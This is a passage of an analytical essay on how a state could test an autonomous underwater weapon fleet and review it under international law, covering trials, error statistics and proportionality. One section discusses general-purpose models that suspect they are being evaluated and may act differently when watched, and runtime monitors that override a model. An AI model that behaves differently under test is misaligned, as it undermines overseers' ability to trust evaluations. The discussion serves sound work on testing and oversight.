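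Even a successful comparison covers only conditions similar to those in the 40 passages. The Department of Defense warns that existing methods cannot validate a simulator in conditions where there are no live data and where the system may behave very differently. For State A, those conditions include a surprise attack by a foreign captain.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the vehicle's real computers, and sometimes its sensors, to the simulated sea. It can reveal delays that a purely digital simulation leaves out. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 100 metres in ten seconds, so if the camera's data arrive ten seconds late, the software may attribute a launch to the wrong ship in a crowded channel. Running the simulator faster than real time can hide this kind of fault.

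Components that work well alone can also interfere with one another. The Department of Defense gives the example of acoustic communication equipment that may disrupt a sonar sensor. State A's underwater vehicles might therefore misclassify ships while transmitting reports, even if they classify them correctly the rest of the time.

### The complete system and the people around it

State A's vehicles fire with nobody aboard, but people still plan the patrols, load the charts, set the limits, maintain the sensors and supervise the fleet. Operational testers should have ordinary sailors do this work, with the training and manuals that the navy will provide. The developer's engineers would know which settings to avoid, whereas sailors might enter the wrong patrol area or fail to notice that marine growth has covered a camera.

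If a supervisor can stop a launch, testers should find out whether that person notices a problem at the end of a long watch or after several uneventful weeks. The Department of Defense wants human monitoring to remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom, which a short demonstration with an alert volunteer would not establish.

The trial also needs realistic traffic, with ferries, fishing boats and ships whose tracking transmitters are off. Testers should cut communications in the middle of some encounters and see what the vehicles do when a recall order fails to arrive. An opposing team should play a foreign navy and choose its own manoeuvres, because vehicles that face only scripted manoeuvres may do well just because the developers trained them on similar ones. (Trials against another state's autonomous systems need additional preparation.)

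These testers should not work for the developer, who has an interest in a good result and may unintentionally choose favourable conditions. But independence can make it harder to understand the system. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many of AI researchers' test methods do not suit US defence programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. An outside team may lack access to the training data or be unable to run the model separately from the rest of the weapon. The Department of Defense advises programme managers to secure such access in the contract, when they can still negotiate for it.

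Testers need this access because a system can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose a vehicle holds fire when a warship passes, but only because a ferry's engines drowned out the warship's sonar signal. The trial would count as a success even though it didn't test how the vehicle responds to warships. If the vehicle records what it detected and how it scored each ship, testers can find such cases and exclude them.

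### What a test range leaves out

Safety rules usually keep civilian ships off a test range, so testers have to supply the traffic themselves. The same few ships may sail past repeatedly in familiar waters. A trial lasts weeks, while State A's vehicles stay at sea indefinitely. The people playing foreign captains know nobody will sink them, so they may not react as frightened captains would. Testers also can't safely fire at a crewed ship, so they have to intercept the launch command before it reaches the missile.

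Even a military with long experience of testing may lack suitable facilities for AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) recounts that the US Air Force set up a dedicated test centre in 1951, partly to reduce its rate of aircraft accidents. But the study found that the Air Force could not yet test AI nearly as rigorously as its other weapons. Federal News Network reports that one of the biggest difficulties was test infrastructure designed for physical weapons. According to Blatt's *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), the study's recommendations included immediate and sustained investment in testing.

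The Pentagon has since published its two guidebooks on developmental testing and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These make the 2023 finding partly out of date on methods, but they don't supply test ranges or simulators. The finding also affects how much weight to give State A's tests in Deeks's scenario. State A put its fleet through the military's standard testing process, which is weak evidence of care if that process was meant for weapons without trained models.

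More money would not solve the whole problem, because operational tests cannot completely cover the conditions in which a system may have to work. The Pentagon's AI office has acknowledged this in a passage the Department of Defense quotes. Users also find new uses for their weapons. According to the Department of Defense, US forces designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for stationary targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. A new commander might similarly send State A's fleet to a different strait. This new use would require new tests, even if the software had not changed.

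State A could fill part of the gap with a silent patrol, in which the vehicles watch the real strait with their launchers empty and record every launch they would have ordered. This would expose them to real captains and ordinary traffic. Errors would also be easy to identify, because almost every ship is harmless. If 5,000 ships pass each year, six months would provide about 2,500 encounters. But there would probably be no attacks during the patrol, so State A would still need staged launches on a range to test whether the fleet would respond to one.

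### The innocent-passage requirement at each stage

The table follows the requirement from the simulator to armed service. All the numbers are invented. The vehicles' firing threshold of 0.95 applies to scores that developers have corrected for the rarity of launches at sea. The number of encounters State A needs at each stage depends on the error rate it has to rule out.

| Stage | Scenarios | Measure | Pass mark | What a failure triggers |
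|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and recordings | A warship passes steadily, stops with engine trouble, fires distress flares, launches a rescue helicopter, gathers intelligence or sails beneath another ship's missile | Launch commands and the highest score in each encounter; share of staged launches detected | No launch commands against ships that have not fired, none of their scores above 0.8, and at least 95% of staged launches detected within ten seconds | Engineers correct the cause and rerun every scenario; if they cannot find it, State A bars firing in those conditions |
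| Hardware in the loop | The same encounters with late data, noise and failed sensors | The same, plus the age of the data behind each decision | The same, with no launch command based on data more than two seconds old | The system returns to the developers, who repeat both stages |
| Operational trial | Role-playing captains choose their manoeuvres among civilian traffic while testers cut communications | Launch commands and sailors' mistakes in setting limits | No launch commands against ships that have not fired, and sailors catch every wrong setting before departure | The trial stops, and the corrected system starts again from the first stage |
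| Silent patrol | Every ship that passes in six months | Launch commands and high scores | No launch commands and no harmless ship above 0.8 | State A postpones arming the fleet and adds the encounter to its permanent tests |
| Armed service | Every ship that passes | The same, plus changes in traffic and sensor data | The same | State A disarms the whole fleet while it investigates |

The limit of 0.8 gives State A a warning before a harmless ship's score reaches 0.95. Without it, a vehicle could give every warship that sails by a score of 0.94 and still pass the test.

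State A should also count its failed trials. If a flawed system has a 30% chance of passing a trial by luck, and each "correction" makes no difference, the chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A report that mentioned only a successful fifth attempt would be misleading. The four earlier failures would also matter to a tribunal deciding whether State A knew of the danger.

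Two warships sailing steadily through the strait is about the simplest scenario in the table. If State A never tested it, the sinking of State B's ships would be hard to call a reasonable mistake. If State A tested it many times and the fleet always held fire, investigators would have to look for a difference between those tests and the day of the sinking.

### Monitoring after deployment

Data from armed service can reveal such differences before anyone fires. A fleet that never launches produces no obvious errors, so State A should examine its near misses, meaning harmless ships whose scores came close to the threshold. If near misses rise from two a month to nine after a new class of ferry enters service, the model may be scoring the new ferries too high.

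State A can also compare recent sensor data with the data from training and testing, which may reveal a shift in conditions before the scores change. The Department of Defense suggests agreeing in advance on the level of performance that triggers intervention. Otherwise, officials may keep finding reasons to wait.

Monitoring recorders take up space and power, so designers have to plan for them early. Records from vehicles that spend long periods underwater may not arrive until weeks after a near miss. State A would have to bring these vehicles within reach of a communication link on a fixed schedule, and treat any that misses a scheduled contact as one it can no longer vouch for.

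### Systems built on general-purpose models

State A might build its fleet around a large general-purpose model instead of a small ship classifier. Such a model could combine sonar contacts, radio messages and intelligence reports into one assessment. In February 2025 the Department of Defense described testing of generative AI, which includes large language models, as still in its infancy and left a fuller treatment for later editions. The models have improved greatly since then, but they are still hard to test for the same reasons.

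People use these models for tasks they were not specifically trained for, so testers have to find out how well the model performs its assigned task and what else it might do with the tools available to it. The model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer when someone rewords a report without changing the facts, so State A would have to run each scenario many times and vary the wording. It would also need its own fixed copy of the model, because a supplier's update to a shared model could change the fleet's behaviour after the tests.

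Some of these models also recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in December 2026 that one such model often considered that it might be under evaluation.

This finding does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Navies still learn from exercises even though the sailors know they are exercises. But predicting field behaviour from tests assumes that a system responds to the same situation in the same way in both. If a model's decisions depend on whether it takes the situation to be real, State A could no longer treat good behaviour in a recognisable test as direct evidence of good behaviour at sea, even if the test copied the weather and the traffic.

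A model that often suspects a test might also mistake a real encounter for one and order a launch because it assumes nobody will get hurt. State A would therefore want to know how often the model suspects a test during real patrols as well as on the range.

The finding has little bearing on a small classifier that turns sonar signals into a score, because such a model has no evident way to reason about whether someone is testing it. It may still respond to peculiarities of the test range, such as the sound of a target ship reused across tests, but this is a case of ordinary distribution shift.

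For a general-purpose model, testers could replay recordings from the silent patrol so that the test contains fewer artificial clues. They could also present the same encounter twice, once described as an exercise and once as real, and compare the model's decisions. A difference would show that the description matters, but matching decisions would be weaker evidence of consistency, because the model may not have believed either description.

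State A could reduce its dependence on these tests by barring the general-purpose model from ordering a launch. The Department of Defense describes a related arrangement called runtime assurance, in which a monitor either uses the trained model's output or switches to a simpler and more dependable system. For State A's fleet, the simpler system could hold fire. Testers would have to show that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable and switches in time. Adding the monitor also creates new ways for the system to fail, such as switching back and forth between the model and the simpler system while a ship is passing.

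### Updates and systems that keep learning

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If State A retrains its model, the new version may make fewer errors overall but some that the old one did not. Suppose the old version gets 300 out of 10,000 scenarios wrong and the new one gets 200 wrong. The update may have corrected 180 errors and introduced 80. If one of the 80 is a launch against a warship in innocent passage, State A should reject the update despite its lower error rate.

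Testers find such cases by running the old scenarios again, which engineers call regression testing. They should add scenarios based on every failure and near miss from the field, and some that the developers have not seen. After a change to the trained model, testers should repeat the whole set, because no one can tell in advance which of the model's outputs the change will affect. A correction to a maintenance display may need much less retesting if the display software is properly separate from the software that controls firing.

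A system that keeps learning at sea would need this retesting continually. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. That might help in a forest but make the vehicle avoid passable brown ground elsewhere. Testers might not notice the change until it caused a problem, since the vehicle would otherwise behave as before.

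Rare events make this more dangerous. New learning can gradually replace what a model learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. State A's vehicles might encounter thousands of harmless ships and no attacks for years, and lose the ability to recognise a launch. Or they might learn from a few false alarms that ships of a certain type are dangerous. Vehicles that learned separately would also diverge, so a test of one would no longer cover the rest.

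The safest remedy is to freeze the model, so that the vehicles would collect data at sea but not learn from it there. Engineers would use the data to train a new version ashore, and testers would put that version through the earlier stages before State A installed it. Each vehicle could check before a patrol that its software exactly matches the approved version.

A system built on a general-purpose model can behave differently even after the model's internal numbers are frozen, if it keeps notes about past encounters and reads them before making its next decision. State A would also have to freeze the instructions, reference documents and tools that the model uses, and either clear the system's notes between patrols or test how they affect its decisions.

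Freezing a model has drawbacks. The Department of Defense notes that a system that can adapt could have significant advantages against a changing enemy, and that excessive retesting delays useful improvements. These arguments are stronger in a war, when an enemy changes tactics every week, than for a fleet guarding a coast in peacetime. State A can usually bring its vehicles home while it tests an update. But a frozen model goes out of date, so its approval should expire on a fixed date unless testers renew it using recent data.

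## How reliable must the system be, and can tests show it?

State A could put its fleet through every stage of testing and still not know whether it was good enough, because no treaty sets a maximum error rate for autonomous weapons. Article 36 requires a weapons review but prescribes no particular method, as Buchan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). In a SIPRI paper on such reviews (2015), Vincent Boulanin notes that a test may find that a weapon recognises a lawful target "30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time". He thinks reviewers can only decide case by case which figure is good enough, since this depends on the intended use, the type of target, the weapon's effect and the environment.

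Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, sets a higher standard in a collection of papers from UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office. He thinks the review must require "a very high level of confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work predictably and reliably as intended, because whoever activates it has to judge the lawfulness of an attack earlier than usual. Deeks also calls for very high confidence, and found little public information about the level states require in practice.

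These phrases leave open both the error rate that the state will accept and how sure it must be that the true rate is no higher. A state could be 99% sure that its system errs in fewer than one encounter in ten, but a system that erred nearly that often would be far too unreliable. The kind of error also matters. Boulanin's percentages describe how often a weapon recognises a lawful target, but a fleet in peacetime meets almost nothing except harmless ships, so State A mainly needs to know how often its vehicles would fire at one.

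One way to choose the rate is to work backwards from the harm. Suppose State A's leaders will accept at most a 5% chance that the fleet wrongly attacks a ship in ten years. With 5,000 ships passing each year, the fleet must handle 50,000 encounters, so its error rate *p* has to satisfy

(1 − *p*)^50,000 ≥ 0.95,

which puts *p* at about one in a million. If the leaders would accept an even chance of a wrongful attack, one in 72,000 would do. Choosing between those figures is a political judgment, and the foreign sailors who bear most of the risk have no say in it. But a tribunal could ask whether State A ever chose a figure. If it never did, it would have trouble showing that its confidence in the fleet was reasonable.

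### What a clean test record shows

The usual way to test for a rare error is to run many encounters and see whether it ever happens. If the fleet wrongly fires in a fraction *p* of harmless encounters, its chance of getting through one encounter without error is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting through *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

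(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the error rate. It takes 2,995 tests without an error to show a rate below one in 1,000, and 29,956 to show a rate below one in 10,000.

The number of tests needed also depends on the level of confidence required. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation study of driverless cars, notes that 95% and 99% are common levels but that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. Showing that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000 takes 693 tests without an error at 50% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. A state would find it hard to defend 50% confidence for a weapon that could start a war.

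A 95% bound means that a system with an error rate right at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. A system can also meet the limit and still be likely to fail the test. If the limit is one error in 1,000 encounters, a system that errs once in 2,000 meets it but has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 tests. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to err only about once in 58,000 encounters.

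If State A's testers see one error, they can still show an error rate below one in 1,000 by running more tests. The error raises the bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so they would need about 4,740 tests in total. They have to set this rule before they start, and restart the count if engineers repair the fault.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

As with the Patriot, most alarms will be false if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is a real attack, and the fleet detects every attack. If it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other encounters, it will produce about 100 false alarms for each true one.

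The table shows how much more reliable the system would have to be for its alarms to be credible, and how many error-free tests would be needed to show this at 95% confidence.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per real attack | Chance that an alarm is right | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% | About 300,000 |
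| 1 in 900,000 | 0.1 | 90% | About 2.7 million |

If its fleet encounters 5,000 ships a year, State A would face a real attack once every 20 years on average. At the false-alarm rate in the first row, the fleet would launch at five harmless ships every year. State A regards a needless sinking as nine times as bad as a missed attack, so it needs alarms that are right nine times in ten, as in the last row. A six-month silent patrol with 2,500 encounters and no false alarms would give an upper bound on the false-alarm rate of only about one in 830. The patrol would have to last 60 years to provide 300,000 encounters, and 540 years to provide 2.7 million.

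Attacks are more common in a crisis. If one encounter in 1,000 were an attack, a system with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would be right in 99% of its alarms. This supports arming the fleet only when tension is high, provided that harmless ships behave as they did before. If nervous foreign captains acted differently and raised the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000, half the alarms would be false.

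Showing that the fleet detects real attacks takes far fewer tests. To establish that it detects at least 95% of launches, State A needs 59 successes in a row. It could stage the attacks on a range, but at sea it would wait more than 1,000 years for 59 real ones. Nearly all the evidence about detection would therefore come from people imitating an enemy.

### Why war undermines the calculation

The formula assumes that the tests are independent of one another and representative of the encounters the fleet will face. Neither assumption fully holds, even in peacetime.

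Independence fails because the same ships return. Suppose State A records 3,000 clean passages, but 300 ships made them, ten each, and results for the same ship have a correlation of 0.5. As with repeated images of one ship, the passages are worth far fewer independent ones, roughly

3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545.

The upper bound on the error rate rises from about one in 1,000 to one in 180.

A record with no errors may also leave out bad weather, as the ship classifier's test images left out fog. Suppose the fleet makes no errors in 30,000 encounters in ordinary weather, which seems to rule out an error rate above one in 10,000. If it errs once in every 100 encounters during storms, and 2% of encounters on patrol happen in storms, its overall error rate is at least one in 5,000.

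State A could test each condition separately and forbid the fleet to fire in those where it performs badly. Buchan describes a reviewer doing this for an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle's use to the favourable conditions. This is sensible, but it requires many more tests. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 in each of 20 conditions takes 59,900 tests without an error.

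In war, the enemy can choose conditions that the system handles badly. An enemy that finds a way to hide a launch from the vehicles will use it every time, whereas storms do not become more frequent just because a classifier handles them badly. A miss rate of 5% on the range could therefore become 100% in battle. The calculation assumes that *p* has a fixed value that testers can gradually estimate, but it may have no fixed value against an adaptive enemy.

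State A also cannot draw a random sample of future crises. In a crisis, foreign ships may sail closer together, switch off their tracking transmitters or point weapons as a warning, and the people giving the orders may not yet hold office. A fleet's records of 10,000 calm passages provide little evidence about these encounters, which its systems are most likely to misinterpret.

*New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2013) cites a 2008 US advisory report which found that target recognition systems had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable on real data after deployment. The report's explanation was that developers had assessed their algorithms on unrealistic, controlled data. The technology has improved greatly since then, but a new system could still fail for the same reason.

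### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Long before modern AI, engineers found limits to what testing can prove about reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered systems such as flight controls, for which designers may require a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Testers who run one copy of such a system until it fails should expect to wait more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

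Repairing faults and projecting the improvement forward does not make the required testing practical. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

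State A cannot multiply the error rates of two programs just because they were written separately. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish that the programs' errors are independent when the rates are this low. If each program errs once in 1,000 encounters, and the second errs in a tenth of the encounters where the first does, both err together once in 10,000 encounters instead of once in a million. State A would have to test the programs together to learn that joint rate.

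IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, its drafters recognise that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A tribunal should therefore not treat a state as careless merely because it lacks statistical proof of an error rate of one in a billion, but it could fairly object if the state had claimed such a rate without that proof.

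Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. State A's fleet partly fits this description, since it assesses only about 5,000 ships a year. A simulator that ran ten encounters a second would complete 300,000 in less than nine hours. Running enough tests is then feasible, and the difficulty is showing that the simulated encounters are representative.

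Knowledge of the design can also reduce the number of tests needed, but this depends on an assumption. Suppose State A's engineers believe that the fleet's error rate is either one in a million or, if they have overlooked something, one in 10,000. If they initially think the two are equally likely, about 30,000 tests without an error will make them 95% sure of the lower rate. If they are already 90% sure of it, about 7,500 are enough. Testing alone would take three million encounters to show a rate of one in a million, so most of the engineers' confidence comes from their belief that no rate in between is possible. An outside reviewer would want to see what supports that belief.

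Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

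Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven nearly the shorter of those distances. Waymo (2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Its city-by-city figures (2026) show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, a reduction of 55, which implies about three such crashes where the human benchmark would predict 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of crashes in general, which found 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

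This is strong evidence that a machine can be safer than people at a complicated task in public, but weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their threshold. The result also depends on where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that they drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

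State A could not build a comparable record. Every mile exposes a taxi to the hazards it has to handle, and it can have many minor crashes before a fatal one, which gives engineers a chance to correct faults. State A's fleet could record harmless passages during silent patrols, but it would meet almost no real attacks. Its engineers also could not learn from minor accidents first, because sinking a foreign warship has no minor equivalent.

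### Can fielding such a weapon be reasonable at all?

If no feasible test can show that a weapon of this kind would have an acceptable error rate in war, it may be unreasonable for any state to field one. Several organisations have concluded this about some or all autonomous weapons, for different reasons.

The ICRC's main technical concern is unpredictability. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, prohibit those that target people, and restrict the rest. Davison suggests that a reviewer might accept a stationary missile-defence system that does one task in a simple environment for a limited time, while an operator watches and can intervene. The reviewer might judge an unsupervised weapon that searches a wide area for a long time very differently. State A's fleet is much more like the second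 weapon.

Davison also calls systems that set their own goals, or that learn and adapt in use, arguably "inherently unpredictable". State A could answer part of this objection by freezing its model, but it could not stop foreign navies from changing how they behave.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised a narrower objection in its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use them to power fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. Better models and better evidence could in principle overcome this objection. Because the objection concerned general-purpose models, it does not directly apply to a small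 classifier that detects missile launches.

For many campaigners, no test result would be enough. Human Rights Watch (2018) wants the Martens Clause to be central to the assessment of fully autonomous weapons. Under this clause of humanitarian law, people whom no treaty protects in a given situation are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If letting a machine decide to kill offends public conscience, it does so even when the machine never makes a mistake. Buchan replies that state practice supports using the clause to interpret other rules, but not as a separate test that a weapon must pass. The clause also has little bearing on the resort to force, because it concerns how people are treated once a conflict has begun.

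Opponents of a general prohibition point out that people also make fatal errors, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A machine need not fire out of fear or anger, and it can hold its fire even when doing so risks its own destruction. These points are a reason to compare machines with people instead of with perfection, but they do not establish that any particular machine would perform better.

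Some attacks also arrive too fast for a person to respond. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and travels at 300 metres a second leaves about 80 seconds, and a salvo leaves less time for each missile. This is a convincing reason to automate shooting down the missiles, where a mistake usually wastes an interceptor. It is a weaker reason to automate sinking the ship that launched them, because the ship may still be there after an officer has looked at the evidence. Speed therefore matters most where a wrong decision tends to do the least harm, although an interceptor can destroy an airliner or a friendly jet.

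Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that reviewers should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user, rather than treat reliability as a property of the weapon alone. A rifle that works well in a laboratory may jam in a desert, and a trained marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. Another of Wood's examples is a missile that homes in on the strongest source of radio waves. If its users launch it where civilian transmitters are operating, it may well hit one, but it will have behaved as they should have expected.

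This is a good reason to reject blanket approval or condemnation based on a single score. But the point helps State A less than it would help an army unit, because nobody is holding the weapon when State A's vehicles fire. Skilled users can still maintain the sensors and choose the patrol area, but they cannot notice at the last moment that a ship is in distress rather than a threat.

Wood also denies that a system must be unreliable just because nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. Nobody can see inside a combat dog or a soldier either, and both may be highly reliable. A system can be unpredictable in a single case but predictable over many. A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it can predict its yearly takings very well. Likewise, State A could learn its fleet's error rate from thousands of representative encounters without being able to explain each score.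 In a crisis, the error rate becomes unpredictable too, because nobody knows how far the tested rate still applies.

Buchan's position lies between the two camps. Even with help from technical experts, reviewers may be unable to determine whether a weapon that uses modern AI can comply with the law, and may therefore strictly limit its use or prohibit it entirely. This view seems right for the resort to force. A supervised interceptor with a long record against missiles can pass a demanding review. A fleet that fires only after it detects a launch might pass in some waters, if its makers can show that conditions in the simulator and on the silent patrol resemble those it will meet. No state could currently produce the evidence needed to approve a fleet that attacks based on a prediction of what a captain will do next.

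### What a comparison with people would need

To claim that its fleet is safer than human crews, State A needs to know how often human crews are wrong, but no navy has published a good figure. Investigators record the disasters, but nobody counts the thousands of times a crew correctly left an approaching ship or aircraft alone. The Pentagon's figures for Maven included human analysts but did not separate the two kinds of error.

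State A could measure a baseline by giving crews and vehicles the same encounters, with the same sensor data and the same time to decide. It would have to count missed attacks as well as wrongful launches, since a crew could avoid every wrongful launch by never firing. Suppose both face 2,000 difficult but harmless encounters, and the crews fire in six of them and the vehicles in none. If the two were equally prone to error, there would be only one chance in 64 that the crews would make all six errors. The result would be good evidence that the vehicles are better at those encounters.

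The trial would not measure the crews' or the vehicles' error rate at sea, where only one encounter in 1,000 may be difficult. The crews would also know that nobody could die, which might make them quicker to fire. And an equal average error rate would not make the fleet as safe as the crews, because vehicles with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day.

Wood proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. State A could also compare a third arrangement, in which an officer sees the system's assessment and decides whether to launch. If this arrangement makes fewer errors than either the machine or an unaided crew, the autonomous fleet has to outperform it.

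Having officers check the machine's alarms also makes the system much easier to prove safe. Suppose State A shows with 29,956 clean tests that the machine raises a false alarm in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. It then collects 29 of the machine's false alarms from earlier searches and simulations, mixes them with real launches, and shows them to officers on watch. If the officers reject all 29, State A can be 95% confident that they would reject at least 90% of such alarms. Together, the two results imply a wrongful launch in fewer than one encounter in 100,000. State A can be at least 90% confident of this, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. Showing the same for the machine alone would take about ten times as many tests.

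The calculation assumes that false alarms at sea resemble those in the trial, and that officers judge them as carefully as they did in the trial. Automation bias could make them less careful, so State A would have to keep repeating the trial, without warning and during ordinary watches, for as long as the fleet is armed.

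## How can the system be kept to necessary and proportionate force?

A fleet that recognised every attack correctly could still use force unlawfully, by firing when a milder response would have worked or by doing more damage than was needed to stop the attack. Counting launches at harmless ships in tests does not detect either problem.

### Necessity

Roscini lists negotiation, economic sanctions, law enforcement and cyber defences short of force among the alternatives that a state must consider before using force. A state need not try them first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Once an attack is under way, lawyers nearly always presume that the alternatives would fail, since a state under missile fire is not expected to negotiate.

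Necessity is much harder to show before an attack begins. Scholars still disagree about whether a state may strike first. Roscini thinks that if the law allows it, the expected attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. An attack that is merely possible gives no right to use force.

Necessity also diminishes after an attack ends, unless more attacks are likely. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found American measures unnecessary because they began several months after El Salvador's government had repelled the main rebel offensive. Force used too late looks like a reprisal, which the law prohibits. If a State B ship fires one missile and sails for home, a vehicle that meets it two days later generally may not sink it, even if the vehicle correctly identifies it as the attacker.

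A machine could easily miss two other conditions that Roscini describes. The defending state should generally demand that the attacker stop, unless a demand would be pointless. A system that decides for itself must therefore send the demand or give a person time to send it. Under Article 51, the right of self-defence also lasts only until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Roscini argues that only effective measures suspend the right, so someone has to judge whether they are working, which an underwater vehicle's sensors cannot do.

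### Two rules called proportionality

Lawyers measure proportionality in self-defence in two ways. Some compare the size of the response with that of the attack. *Oil Platforms* gives this view some support, because the ICJ weighed the destruction of two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft against the mining of one American warship, which did not sink and whose crew all survived.

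Most scholars, including Roscini, instead compare the response with its purpose, which is to stop the attack. Otherwise a state might be unable to lawfully repel an invasion because an effective defence would do more damage than the invaders had done so far. A response far larger than the attack is still evidence that the state wanted to punish its enemy.

Roscini's other factors are how long the response lasts, where it takes place, which targets and weapons the state chooses, and how much total harm it does. For example, Britain generally did not attack military targets on the Argentine mainland when it retook the Falkland Islands. By contrast, the ICJ held that Uganda acted disproportionately when it responded to cross-border raids by taking Congolese airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from Uganda's border.

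Humanitarian law's proportionality rule applies to each attack separately and covers only civilian harm. The proportionality rule for self-defence applies to the whole response and also covers harm to military personnel and equipment.

Suppose one State B frigate fires on State A's coast. Twenty of State A's vehicles detect the launch, and each sinks a different State B warship. If there are no civilians on or near the ships, each attack satisfies the proportionality rule of humanitarian law. But State A has sunk 20 ships to stop one, so the response as a whole fails the self-defence test. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ likewise refused to assess one set of American attacks separately from the larger operation they belonged to.

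Roscini notes that destroying a civilian business that finances the attacker's war might, in rare cases, be essential to stopping the attack. The law of self-defence could then permit the destruction, but humanitarian law would still forbid it.

The example of the 20 ships also shows a design problem, because a vehicle that checks only its own shots cannot detect when the fleet as a whole is using too much force.

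### Can a machine apply these rules?

Roscini doubts that programmers can turn necessity and proportionality into code. A speed limit is easy to encode because it is a number, but necessity depends on what is reasonable and proportionality on what is excessive, and both depend heavily on context. Roscini adds that AI systems can detect objects but cannot understand concepts or reason abstractly. That claim relies on a 2019 ICRC report and is out of date, because current general-purpose models can reason about abstract concepts, including legal ones.

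It is still hard to check whether a model's legal judgment is right. Deeks and colleagues note that states disagree about these rules, rarely treat them as rigid, and change their views when governments change. A state reluctant to use force would also choose different training examples than a state more willing to fight.

Suppose State A asks ten lawyers whether force was necessary in each of 500 simulated crises, and all ten agree on 350. Testers can measure how often the model gives the agreed answer. They have no agreed answer to test against in the other 150, where careful judgment matters most. A score of 98% on the 350 agreed cases would be weak evidence of how well the model judges the rest.

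Deeks and colleagues are more hopeful about proportionality. They compare it to the estimates of collateral damage that armed forces already make, and think an effective solution may be only a matter of time. This seems right for predicting how much damage a response will do, but better predictions do not settle how much damage is too much.

Roscini also worries that AI prediction will stretch the meaning of "imminent". Some commentators have suggested that if AI can predict attacks better than people can, the law should let states act earlier. In Roscini's example, a system predicts from a foreign leader's psychology, past behaviour and weapons that the leader will sooner or later attack a neighbour. The neighbour might then claim a right to remove the leader first.

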